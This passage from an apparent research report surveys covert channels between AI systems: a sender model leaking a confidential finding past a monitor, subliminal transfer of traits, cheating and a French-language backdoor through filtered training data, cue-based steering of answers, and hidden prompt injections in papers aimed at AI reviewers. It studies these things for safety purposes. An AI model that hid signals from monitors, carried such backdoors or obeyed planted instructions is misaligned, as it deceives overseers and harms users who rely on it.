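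The conditions also favoured learning. The two models shared a reward, got reliable feedback every round and saw the same report each time, so any change in wording stood out. The monitor judged each message alone, whereas one that kept a history might notice that the sender's phrasing varied for no apparent reason. An earlier version of the experiment, with a different report, monitor and form of feedback, was much less successful, and only two of 20 confidential Sol games met the researchers' standard for a working channel. All seven games in which the sender had permission to signal met it, though those games differed in other ways too. The 98.8% figure comes from one favourable setting and is weak evidence of how often agents at work would work out a code.

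The hidden signal clearly determined what the receiver did, so in that sense one model steered another. But the message did not have to overcome a refusal. The receiver's job was to block the malicious connection, it earned a point for doing so, and its instructions did not forbid it to infer the finding. The sender broke its duty of confidentiality, and that leak was the harm.

More worryingly, the substitution test showed that after 60 rounds of helpful signals, the receiver blocked the wrong connection whenever an update pointed to it. A sender that began to mislead the receiver at that stage could probably have chosen the receiver's next action, at least until the feedback exposed the deception. It could still only have chosen from four actions the receiver was already allowed to take.

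### Slang that anyone can see

In the same month, Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reported on an experiment by the New York company Emergence, which placed groups of ten agents in eight simulated worlds for 16 days. The share of messages that the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the world run on Google's Gemini and 50% in the one run on GPT-5.5, but stayed below 5% for almost the whole experiment in two others. Some terms were fairly easy to work out, such as "cold read", which agents in one world used 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settles a dispute.

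Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody has shown the agents to be hiding their conversations deliberately, although the headline suggests it. The agents were neither told to invent expressions nor rewarded for it, and Emergence ran each world only once. Baronchelli, who has studied such conventions for twenty years, expects them to arise wherever agents meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate, because a shared term saves explaining everything again. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), a later study that Baronchelli co-wrote, followed names coined in more than 2.5 million messages and found that few of them caught on.

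Slang and the code in the security updates both develop through repeated contact, but only slang lets a monitor detect that it has missed something. The security updates were in plain English from the start, so the monitor could interpret every word, and it approved them.

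## Traits passed on through training data

The two models in the security-update game learned their code by rereading their own records, and their parameters stayed the same throughout. Developers also often train one model on text that another has written, which changes the trained model's parameters. In distillation, they train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". This is usually cheaper than building the student from scratch. They may first filter the outputs to remove anything the student shouldn't learn.

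*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) showed that a teacher model's traits can get through such a filter. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires the teacher's traits by training on the teacher's seemingly unrelated output.

### Owls in number sequences

The researchers create a "teacher" by giving an ordinary model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love owls. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that breaks a strict format. Then they take the original model, without the system prompt, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the remaining lists. Finally, they ask this "student" about its favourite animal.

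Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Both groups trained on numbers, so number training alone can't explain the difference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code.

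The filter may have missed something. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised this possibility in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, and there is some evidence for it. Anna Sztyber-Betley, one of the researchers, says in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find* that the owl-loving teacher often wrote 121, the number of the snowy owl's plate in *Birds of America*. An eagle-loving teacher often wrote 747, perhaps because of the Boeing 747.

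Such associations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify the trait behind them better than chance. The researchers also found that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, passed traits to another copy of the same model but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the signal were a fact about a famous bird book, Qwen2.5 could presumably have picked it up too.

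### Misbehaviour through filtered data

The researchers first noticed the effect in a misaligned model, meaning one that behaved in ways its developers did not want. They had trained a chatbot to write flawed code, and it began to act like an internet troll in general. When they asked it for random numbers, it kept producing 666 and 420. They removed the numbers with bad associations and trained a second model on the rest, and that model also began to give harmful answers.

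Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student model's reply to a harmless prompt from a user who had had enough of her husband. When asked the equally harmless question of what it would do as ruler of the world, the same model proposed to end suffering by eliminating humanity.

Number lists are artificial training data, but Cloud and colleagues got a similar result with step-by-step reasoning, which developers do use. They had a misaligned teacher solve math problems and kept only the solutions that were correct and contained no misaligned reasoning. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

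In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested actions as well as answers. They used a chess game that an agent can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They modified a Qwen model until it won 90.6% of its games, then trained three students on 100,000 number sequences it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unmodified or randomly modified teachers.

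The same team passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained on numbers alone, answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained one of those names, and never when it contained a man's name or no name.

At each position, these students trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, not just on the token it chose. A person reading the lists would see only the chosen tokens. When the researchers trained a student only on the numbers as written, it still acquired the backdoor, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. The rate of French answers peaked at 17% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training.

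### Why imitation carries the trait along

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. If the student and teacher start from the same weights (parameters), one small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, can show how a trait passes through training data. The model writes the number *u* + 2*v*, and its liking for owls is *v*. The teacher and student both start with *u* and *v* at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *v* to 0.1, which also changes its number to 0.2. The student is trained only on the 0.2. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so the student ends up with *u* = 0.04 and *v* = 0.08. It now writes the same number as the teacher and has acquired most of the teacher's liking for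 owls.

The general argument has the same form. Let *d* be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a table of how much each output shifts when each weight moves slightly. The trait then changes the teacher's outputs by about *Jd*. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

Δ = η *J*ᵀ*Jd*

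and the overlap between its change and the teacher's is

*d* · Δ = η ‖*Jd*‖²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever the trait has changed the outputs the student is copying.

The proof assumes a shared starting point because both models must have the same *J*. Suppose the student's number were *u* − 2*v* instead. Training it to output 0.2 would move it to *u* = 0.04 and *v* = −0.08, which would reduce its preference for owls.

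The proof also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps still lead towards the teacher once it has moved far from the start.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested subliminal learning in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a student network only to match a teacher network's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet across 100 runs the student correctly identified 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% from guessing.

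The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit reading, but 78% of them had a small component in that direction. When the researchers removed this component, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although it matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this network, at least, the small but persistent component caused the effect.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a particular direction. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and that training on the resulting numbers builds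 a similar vector into the student. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher but left the prompt in place, almost none of the preference reached the student. Their account also helps predict which traits will transfer. In one model, four of the 16 animals they tried had vectors that could not steer it at all, and subliminal learning failed for those four.

### Transfer between different models

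According to Blank and colleagues, a steering vector for cats affects a model in two ways. It makes the model write about cats, which any other model could interpret, and it changes which numbers the model produces because of accidental connections in its weights. Filtering leaves only the second effect, which has little influence on a model with different connections. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this account. Transfer was stronger when a model with random noise added to its weights served as both teacher and student.

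The original study found one apparent exception: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. More serious exceptions followed in 2026. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of trials with the small open models Pythia and OLMo, and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

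| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would have produced far fewer such students in every row, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they tried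 to pass letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model.

Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary language. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used an existing dataset of answers for training helpful assistants instead of having a teacher model write new ones. They selected examples that a target system prompt would make slightly more likely, and training on the selection produced the behaviour the prompt described. One student began to answer in Spanish, although its training data contained no Spanish. The method also worked for animal preferences and for an "evil ruler" persona, and the effects carried over to other model families.

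Their explanation is that many weak influences add up. They treat each example as a small push on the model. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but each happens to push the model slightly towards or away from liking them. If the data leaves out nearly all the examples that push away, the rest can add up to a visible change, even though no single example looks unusual. On this view, an owl-loving teacher skews the numbers it generates in the same way. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add that the pushes should work on a second model to the extent that it represents text as the first one does. That would fit the results so far, if different models represent the meaning of sentences more similarly than they represent arbitrary lists of numbers.

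### Steganography without a message

Subliminal learning differs from steganography in that it can happen without a hidden message. The researchers asked the owl-loving teacher for numbers and never told it to pass anything on. The student learned to predict the numbers, not to decode them. Syla and Li likewise warn against treating the process as literal cryptography. In the terms used for the prisoners, this is a covert channel with an unwitting receiver and, usually, an unwitting sender.

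A content filter still fails, as it would against a code, because it checks what the text means and the trait is carried by something other than meaning. The starting weights also function partly like the prisoners' secret key, although nobody agreed on a key. The same list of numbers changes a model that has those weights but leaves most others nearly unchanged.

Cachin's measure of secrecy shows why inspecting examples one at a time doesn't work. Suppose an owl-loving teacher is 1% more likely than a neutral one to have written each list in the data. A single list then gives about 0.014 bits of evidence about who wrote it, too little to be useful to any reader, but ten thousand lists give about 144 bits, which is overwhelming. A monitor with access to both versions of the teacher could add up this evidence, but someone would first have to think of testing for owls.

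A teacher model can pass on more than a preference the student might have had anyway. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have met before, then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday requests. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, as a student trained on the words alone learned the format of the function's outputs but nothing about their values.

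An attacker could also use the effect on purpose, according to Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the study for *Nature* and spoke to Live Science. The attacker would give a model a hidden malicious goal and publish its output as useful training data. If others trained the same base model on that data, their model would acquire the goal. The word steganography would fit this case well because the attacker would intend to pass on the hidden goal, even though the receiver would still know nothing about it.

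### A change in the weights

A jailbreak normally affects one conversation, and the next user meets the same model as before. Subliminal learning changes the weights, so the student can show the trait in later conversations with no attacker present. The user who complained about her husband was not trying to get around any rule, and a program that screened prompts for jailbreaks would have found nothing wrong with hers. (Harmless-looking text can also sway a model from within a prompt, but that influence needs no training and lasts only as long as the text is in front of the model.)

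Subliminal learning would give an attacker far less control than a jailbreak, which can elicit a specific response immediately. It requires thousands of examples and a developer willing to train on them. Even then, it usually makes a behaviour more frequent but not certain.

The trait may also fail to appear in some conversations. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen student models, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In their strongest result with that prompt, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

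Their title refers to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was a by-product of the method. However, Feng (2026) argues in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* that add-ons of any size can produce the effect under suitable conditions, and Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong a word, though there is good evidence that small changes in the set-up can produce or eliminate the effect.

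### Training on other models' outputs

A company that has its current model write training data for the next version may well start both from the same base model, so the requirement of a shared start is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. Cloud and colleagues warn that if the current model has learned to cheat on its tasks, its reasoning could pass on that tendency even when every step looks innocent. A company that trains its own base model on a rival's output has some protection, but the results with ordinary language suggest that it isn't complete.

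Some developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even after they screened the text for bears. Much of this was an ordinary leak, because the teacher's probabilities still included the names of animals. In a related test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one once the researchers excluded those names. A developer who filters only the text would miss this leak, but it is much easier to find than a pattern in numbers.

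Nobody has shown how much this transfer of traits matters in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues say their experiments do not establish it. They note that real training sets are larger and more varied, and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could make transfer stronger. Sztyber-Betley told Science in Poland that "this is a weak effect" and that not every paragraph written by an AI contains a subliminal message.

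Ordinary testing might not catch the cases that do occur. The students with the French backdoor behaved normally on every prompt without a woman's name, so a test without such names would have missed the backdoor. In a passage that Live Science quotes, the *Nature* paper suggests that safety checks may also need to cover where a model and its training data came from. Hollinsworth expects the largest AI companies to pass on bad behaviour by accident more often than through misuse.

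## Harmless-looking wording that sways a model's answers

Subliminal learning works through training, but irrelevant text in a prompt can also sway a model. Two studies from 2026 measured this influence on unwitting models. In one, researchers reversed a model's answer to a moral question by rephrasing an unrelated story. In the other, giving one agent a favourite number made agents further down a chain more likely to name a particular animal.

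### Templates with blanks

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) placed irrelevant text before a question and tested how small details of that text, which they call cues, affected the model's answer. By their definition, a cue neither tells the model which answer to give nor provides evidence about the question.

They generated the prompts from templates, which work like forms with blanks. A template ends in a fixed question and has a number of slots before it, each with its own set of permitted entries. The researchers used four kinds of cue:

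- a list of ten animals, drawn from a pool of 200
- a 20-sentence story about a walk in the woods, with ten ways of phrasing each sentence
- the same story with six versions of each sentence, one clean and five with a small typing error
- a block of 12 technical settings, of the kind that software attaches to a request, with six possible values for each

They paired each kind of cue with three questions that allowed only two answers each: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious. They tried the resulting 12 combinations on 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

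For each model and combination, the researchers filled the slots at random 12,000 times and recorded the probability of each answer. This is a tiny sample of the 10²⁰ possible stories that ten phrasings in each of 20 slots can produce. It can be enough only if each phrasing has roughly the same effect whatever surrounds it, because they then need to estimate only 200 effects.

### Adding up small influences

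To predict a model's answer, Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave every entry in every slot a score and added up the scores. Probabilities are a poor scale for this because they stop at 100%. A nudge that moves one answer from 50% to 60% can't move another from 95% to 105%. The researchers therefore used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Log-odds are zero when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, positive when "yes" is more likely, and have no upper or lower limit. The formula is

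log-odds(*s*) ≈ β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ(*s*ᵢ)

Here *s* is one way of filling all the slots, β₀ is the starting point, and βᵢ(*s*ᵢ) is the score for putting entry *s*ᵢ in slot *i*.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 5% of the time, which is log-odds of ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. One cue that adds 0.3 to the log-odds raises the probability to 6.6%, a change nobody would notice in ordinary use. Ten such cues add 3 and raise the probability to about 51%. Twenty add 6 and raise it to about 95.5%.

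Real models follow the formula fairly well. On prompts the researchers had held back from the fitting, it explained a median of about 75% of the variation in log-odds (measured by R-squared), and between 54% and 93% in nine cases out of ten. Some of the remaining variation comes from cues that affect one another. In a smaller test, the researchers gave each of ten slots only two possible animals so that they could try all 1,024 lists on a Qwen model. Individual animals accounted for 87.3% of the variation, and interactions between pairs brought the total to 96.8%.

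In a random prompt, most of the cues cancel out. To find prompts whose cues push the answer in the same direction, the researchers ran the 100 prompts with the highest predicted log-odds and the 100 with the lowest, then kept the most extreme in each direction. On average, the gap between those two prompts was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

The researchers' most striking example used a six-sentence version of the story and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With the original wording, the model answered "no" to the moral question with 94% probability. After they paraphrased each sentence, it answered "yes" with 99.93% probability. A different set of paraphrases lowered the probability of "yes" to 0.000024%. The question and the events of the story were the same each time.

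The shift toward "yes" was about 10 units of log-odds, or 1.7 per sentence on average. A cue of that size multiplies the odds by more than five, so these cues were fewer and much stronger than those in the worked example.

### How irrelevant the cues are

Some of the cues are more relevant than they look. When a model was asked whether it preferred 5 or 7, the technical settings could include a priority level of 5, which sometimes accounted for much of the effect. The connection is less obvious in the animal lists. Qwen2.5-32B answered "yes" to causing one harm almost every time when the list included wasps, vipers and vultures, while it answered "no" when the list included penguins and red pandas. The list that led Claude Sonnet 5 to call itself conscious included chimpanzees and dolphins. None of these animals is evidence about the question, but a person can see how they might be associated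 with the answers. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may be weakly correlated with one of the answers, through associations that many models share.

The effect usually didn't depend on one or two words. The Qwen2.5-32B lists scored 9.3 on a scale from 1, where a single animal produced the whole effect, to 10, where all ten animals contributed equally. A monitor searching for a single suspicious word would therefore have found nothing.

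The monitor might still have found the text odd. Some of the rephrased stories read as though the writer had overused a thesaurus, the misspelled ones had errors in most sentences, and a walk in the woods is a strange way to introduce a moral question. But the monitor could not have learned which answer the wording favoured by reading the text closely.

### Other models, and models that reason

If the cues work through shared associations, prompts found on one model should affect others. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested this by giving each model's two most extreme prompts to the other 15 models. The prompt chosen to produce more of a given answer usually still produced more of it than the prompt chosen to produce less, especially when the two models came from the same family. The transfer was statistically significant for the animal lists and for some of the paraphrases and technical settings,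 but the researchers do not report significant transfer for typing errors. This fits findings on subliminal learning, where traits passed between different models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

The test is lenient, though, because chance alone would put the two prompts in the right order half the time, and a pair can pass without changing the second model's usual answer.

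The researchers found that the irrelevant text still swayed several models that reason before they answer. They couldn't read these models' answer probabilities directly, so they estimated the cue scores from each model's answers to between 2,500 and 12,000 random prompts. They then collected 100 new answers to each of the winning prompts.

| Model | Cue | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
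| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | Says it is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typing errors | Accepts causing one harm | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Rejects causing one harm | 8% | 76% |

The researchers selected these cases. To save money, they first screened the commercial models and focused mostly on combinations where random prompts already produced a mixture of answers. The test of Sol also used a different kind of cue and worded the question differently. The results show that reasoning doesn't reliably protect an answer that could have gone either way, but they don't show how many answers are like that.

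### Linked tokens

The study of agents in a chain grew out of an earlier finding about animals and numbers. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that some tokens with unrelated meanings are linked inside a model, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

Their explanation is about space. Just before a model picks its next token, its internal state is a list of a few thousand numbers, *h*. Every token *t* in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, *u*ₜ, and the model scores the token by multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up the results:

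score(*t*) = *u*ₜ · *h*

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, too many for each to have a direction at right angles to all the others. Similarly, two arrows on a sheet of paper can be at right angles, but a third must lean towards or away from at least one of them. If a prompt shifts *h* in the direction that favours "owl", it also raises the score of any number whose direction leans the same way.

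The link should also work in reverse. Zur and colleagues told a Qwen model to love a number linked to cats, and the probability that it would name cats as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This method, which they call subliminal prompting, worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

Later results suggest that linked tokens are only part of the explanation. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) compared how closely the vectors for animal and number tokens aligned with how strongly prompting with the number favoured the animal. The correlation was 0.19 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.11 in a 70-billion-parameter one. Velmurugan found no positive association between animals and numbers in two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into several tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* suggests that the training-time effect doesn't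 need such links.

### A favourite number in a chain of agents

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used trial and error to find numbers that sway a model's answers. They told an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B to love each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers in turn, and for each target animal they kept the ten numbers that most increased the agent's preference for that animal.

They then arranged six agents in a chain, all running the same model. They told the first agent in its system prompt to love one of the chosen numbers, and in the opening message to make sure everyone mentioned the number often. The first agent replied and wrote an order for the second, which did the same for the third, and so on. The other five had an ordinary system prompt that encouraged them to form their own opinions.

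After each conversation, the researchers showed every agent the messages it had sent and received, and asked it 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded the fewer than 1% of conversations that named the target animal. They also repeated the experiment with ten random numbers, because an enthusiastic conversation about any number can change which animal a model names.

The number with the strongest effect for lions made the first agent about 1,386 times as likely to name them as a model that had not taken part in any conversation. For the sixth agent, the largest increase was 9.4 times. These ratios make the change in behaviour look larger than it was. No agent can name lions more than 100% of the time, so the starting rate must have been below 0.08%, and the sixth agent could have named them in at most about 0.7% of its answers.

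The random numbers are a fairer comparison. On average, the chosen numbers led the second agent to name the target animal 1.7 to 8.4 times as often as random numbers did, depending on the animal. By the sixth agent, the ratio had fallen to between 1.0 and 2.1, and the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Letting replies travel back up the chain made no significant difference.

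A monitor would have seen one agent urging the others to talk about a number, which is odd enough to investigate, but nothing that pointed to lions. The agents repeated the number because they had been asked to, and picked up the preference for lions along with it. Weckbecker and colleagues expect the link between the number and the preference to be specific to each model, so an agent built on a different model might adopt the number without the preference. They present the method as a way to evade both monitors and paraphrasing, but they didn't test it against either.

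### Truthfulness after two hops

A preference for lions is harmless, so Weckbecker and colleagues also tested whether a number could make agents less truthful. They used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with 684 questions that invite common misconceptions. They picked the ten numbers that produced the lowest accuracy in a single agent and the ten that produced the highest, then passed each one along a chain of three agents.

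| Agent | Average accuracy, numbers chosen to lower it | Average accuracy, numbers chosen to raise it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 71.8% | 1.0 points |
| Second | 73.2% | 73.8% | 0.6 points |
| Third | 73.8% | 74.2% | 0.4 points |

The gap is statistically significant even for the third agent, but it amounts to fewer than three questions out of 684. Talking about a number at all seems to have lowered the score much more. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral system prompt and no conversation, and the third agent scored 4.5 to 4.9 points lower than that, whichever kind of number it had been told about. An explicit instruction to be evil lowered the score to 63.4%.

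The chain ended two hops from the agent with the planted number, so the study has no truthfulness results for longer chains. Choosing a popular misconception on a multiple-choice test is also very different from deceiving someone in a way that harms them. Weckbecker and colleagues call the effect modest. Their original subtitle began with "Viral Misalignment", but the ICML conference lists *Thought Virus* with the subtitle "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems", which fits the evidence better.

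### From a swayed answer to a harmful action

Neither study asked a model to do anything harmful. The moral question in *Model Hypnosis* is an abstract dilemma on which thoughtful people disagree, and a model that answers "no" 94% of the time is not refusing anything. A trained refusal may be much harder to change. If a model would comply with some dangerous request once in a million attempts (a log-odds of −13.8), twenty cues that each add 0.3 to the log-odds would raise that to about once in 2,500. The 10 units that reversed the answer about the story would raise it to about 2%, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. These estimates hold only if refusals follow the same formula as the forced choices, which neither study tested.

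A little evidence suggests that firm decisions are harder to change. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether to block individual steps by an agent. Renaming the agent's tools made Haiku block safe steps more often, by 23 percentage points, and rewording a marker of where some text came from made it block them less often, by 17 points. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step in both cases. The sample was only 64 steps, and a new tool name may be a reasonable cause for doubt.

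*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) came closer to the question by measuring harmful actions directly. Kim gave three Qwen3 agents 52 harmful tasks in Korean, each phrased in six ways. Urgent wording led to the most unsafe tool use, in 5.8% of attempts by the smallest model and 15.4% by the largest, compared with 0% and 5.1% for neutral wording. However, the urgent requests also suggested skipping the usual checks, a relevant difference from the neutral ones. Without that suggestion, urgent requests still led to more unsafe actions than neutral ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

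A cue may affect a model's answers more than its actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, wrote 300 pairs of situations that differed in a single fact, which made a proposed action either safe or unsafe. In all six models they tested, the fact had more influence overall on the model's verdict about the action than on its choice of what to do next. In the most extreme case, GLM-4.7-Flash said to block 59.4% of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but chose the unsafe action 98.3% of the time when it had to continue the task. The facts were plainly relevant, so the result may not carry over to subtle cues, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model's forced-choice answers predict its behaviour.

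### What a model would need to do this unaided

In both studies, people chose the target answer and designed the search for the cues. The search is mostly repetition, and a model with free access to the receiver, or to a copy of it, could probably run one. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a robustness benchmark, already automates part of this by having a language model repeatedly query another model to find rewordings or irrelevant background that flip the other model's decision.

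An agent that meets the receiver only during shared work would find it harder to steer, because it can't run thousands of trial prompts on the receiver without somebody noticing. It would have to practise on a different model, and the cues it found might not transfer. The evidence that cues transfer between models is weaker than the evidence that they can steer a model researchers could test freely.

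The sender would also have less control over the text. The prompts in *Model Hypnosis* contained little besides the cues and the question, whereas a message between working agents has to be useful and arrives among instructions and other messages that the sender may never see. One result suggests that cues can still work in unfamiliar surroundings. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded the sentence around their animal lists in 15 ways, and each rewording shifted the answers as a whole but left the effects of the individual animals almost unchanged. However, they reworded only that one sentence, and a defence that rewrote the cues themselves would probably weaken their effect.

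Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe hidden signalling between agents as a theoretical possibility. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to let one model choose the wording of ordinary, useful messages to another, and show that the receiver takes a harmful action it refuses when the same content is worded differently.

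## Instructions planted by people that spread from agent to agent

People who want to steer a model usually write down what they want and put it where the model will read it and nobody else will look, which is easier than using favourite numbers or reworded stories. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection. It becomes a problem between AI systems when the instruction also gets the model to pass it on.

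### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that some researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers now give the file to a chatbot and ask for its opinion. Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 papers, mostly in computer science. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia, according to the passage Schneier quotes in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

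Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search and found 18 papers, all on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained instructions for the model to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with strengths to call outstanding and a few minor, easily fixed weaknesses to list. Many of the hidden texts were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Smithsonian Magazine reported that *Nature* also counted 18 preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

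These counts are minimums. An author could include the text while a paper is under review and delete it before anyone else sees the file, and the searches would miss that paper.

The hidden sentences were in white letters on a white page, or in letters too small to notice. A PDF file stores characters along with their colour and size, and software that prepares the file for a language model often extracts only the characters. The model then receives the hidden sentence in the same form as the rest of the paper. Lin suggests that journals screen submissions by comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text it can recognise in a picture of the page.

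The simplest of these instructions probably did little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of one that asked for praise and no criticism. The model criticised the paper anyway, and its review was just as positive overall without the hidden text. In Lin's test, hidden text made no difference when the user had asked for a critical review. But more elaborate text can work much better. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which it raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

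ICML, a large machine-learning conference, responded within days. Its *Publication Ethics* calls it scientific misconduct to hide a prompt that asks for a favourable review, even though the conference had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to use language models. It compares this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among accepted papers but did not revoke the acceptances because the conference was about a week away.

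Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin is unconvinced, because a real trap would ask for something that doesn't benefit the author, such as a review of a different paper.

### Conferences set their own traps

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML itself set a trap of this kind in 2026. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added hidden text to the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by accident. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every match.

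The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken that agreement.

It probably missed many more. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to a chatbot and paste in the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model.

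ICML's trap was also a covert channel that worked outside a laboratory. The organisers hid a message that a model carried into the wording of a review, and the reviewer sent it back to them without knowing it was there. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The request was harmless, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have followed a dangerous one.

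NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid prompts in papers the same year. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, converts papers to Word files, which can make hidden text visible. He told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors.

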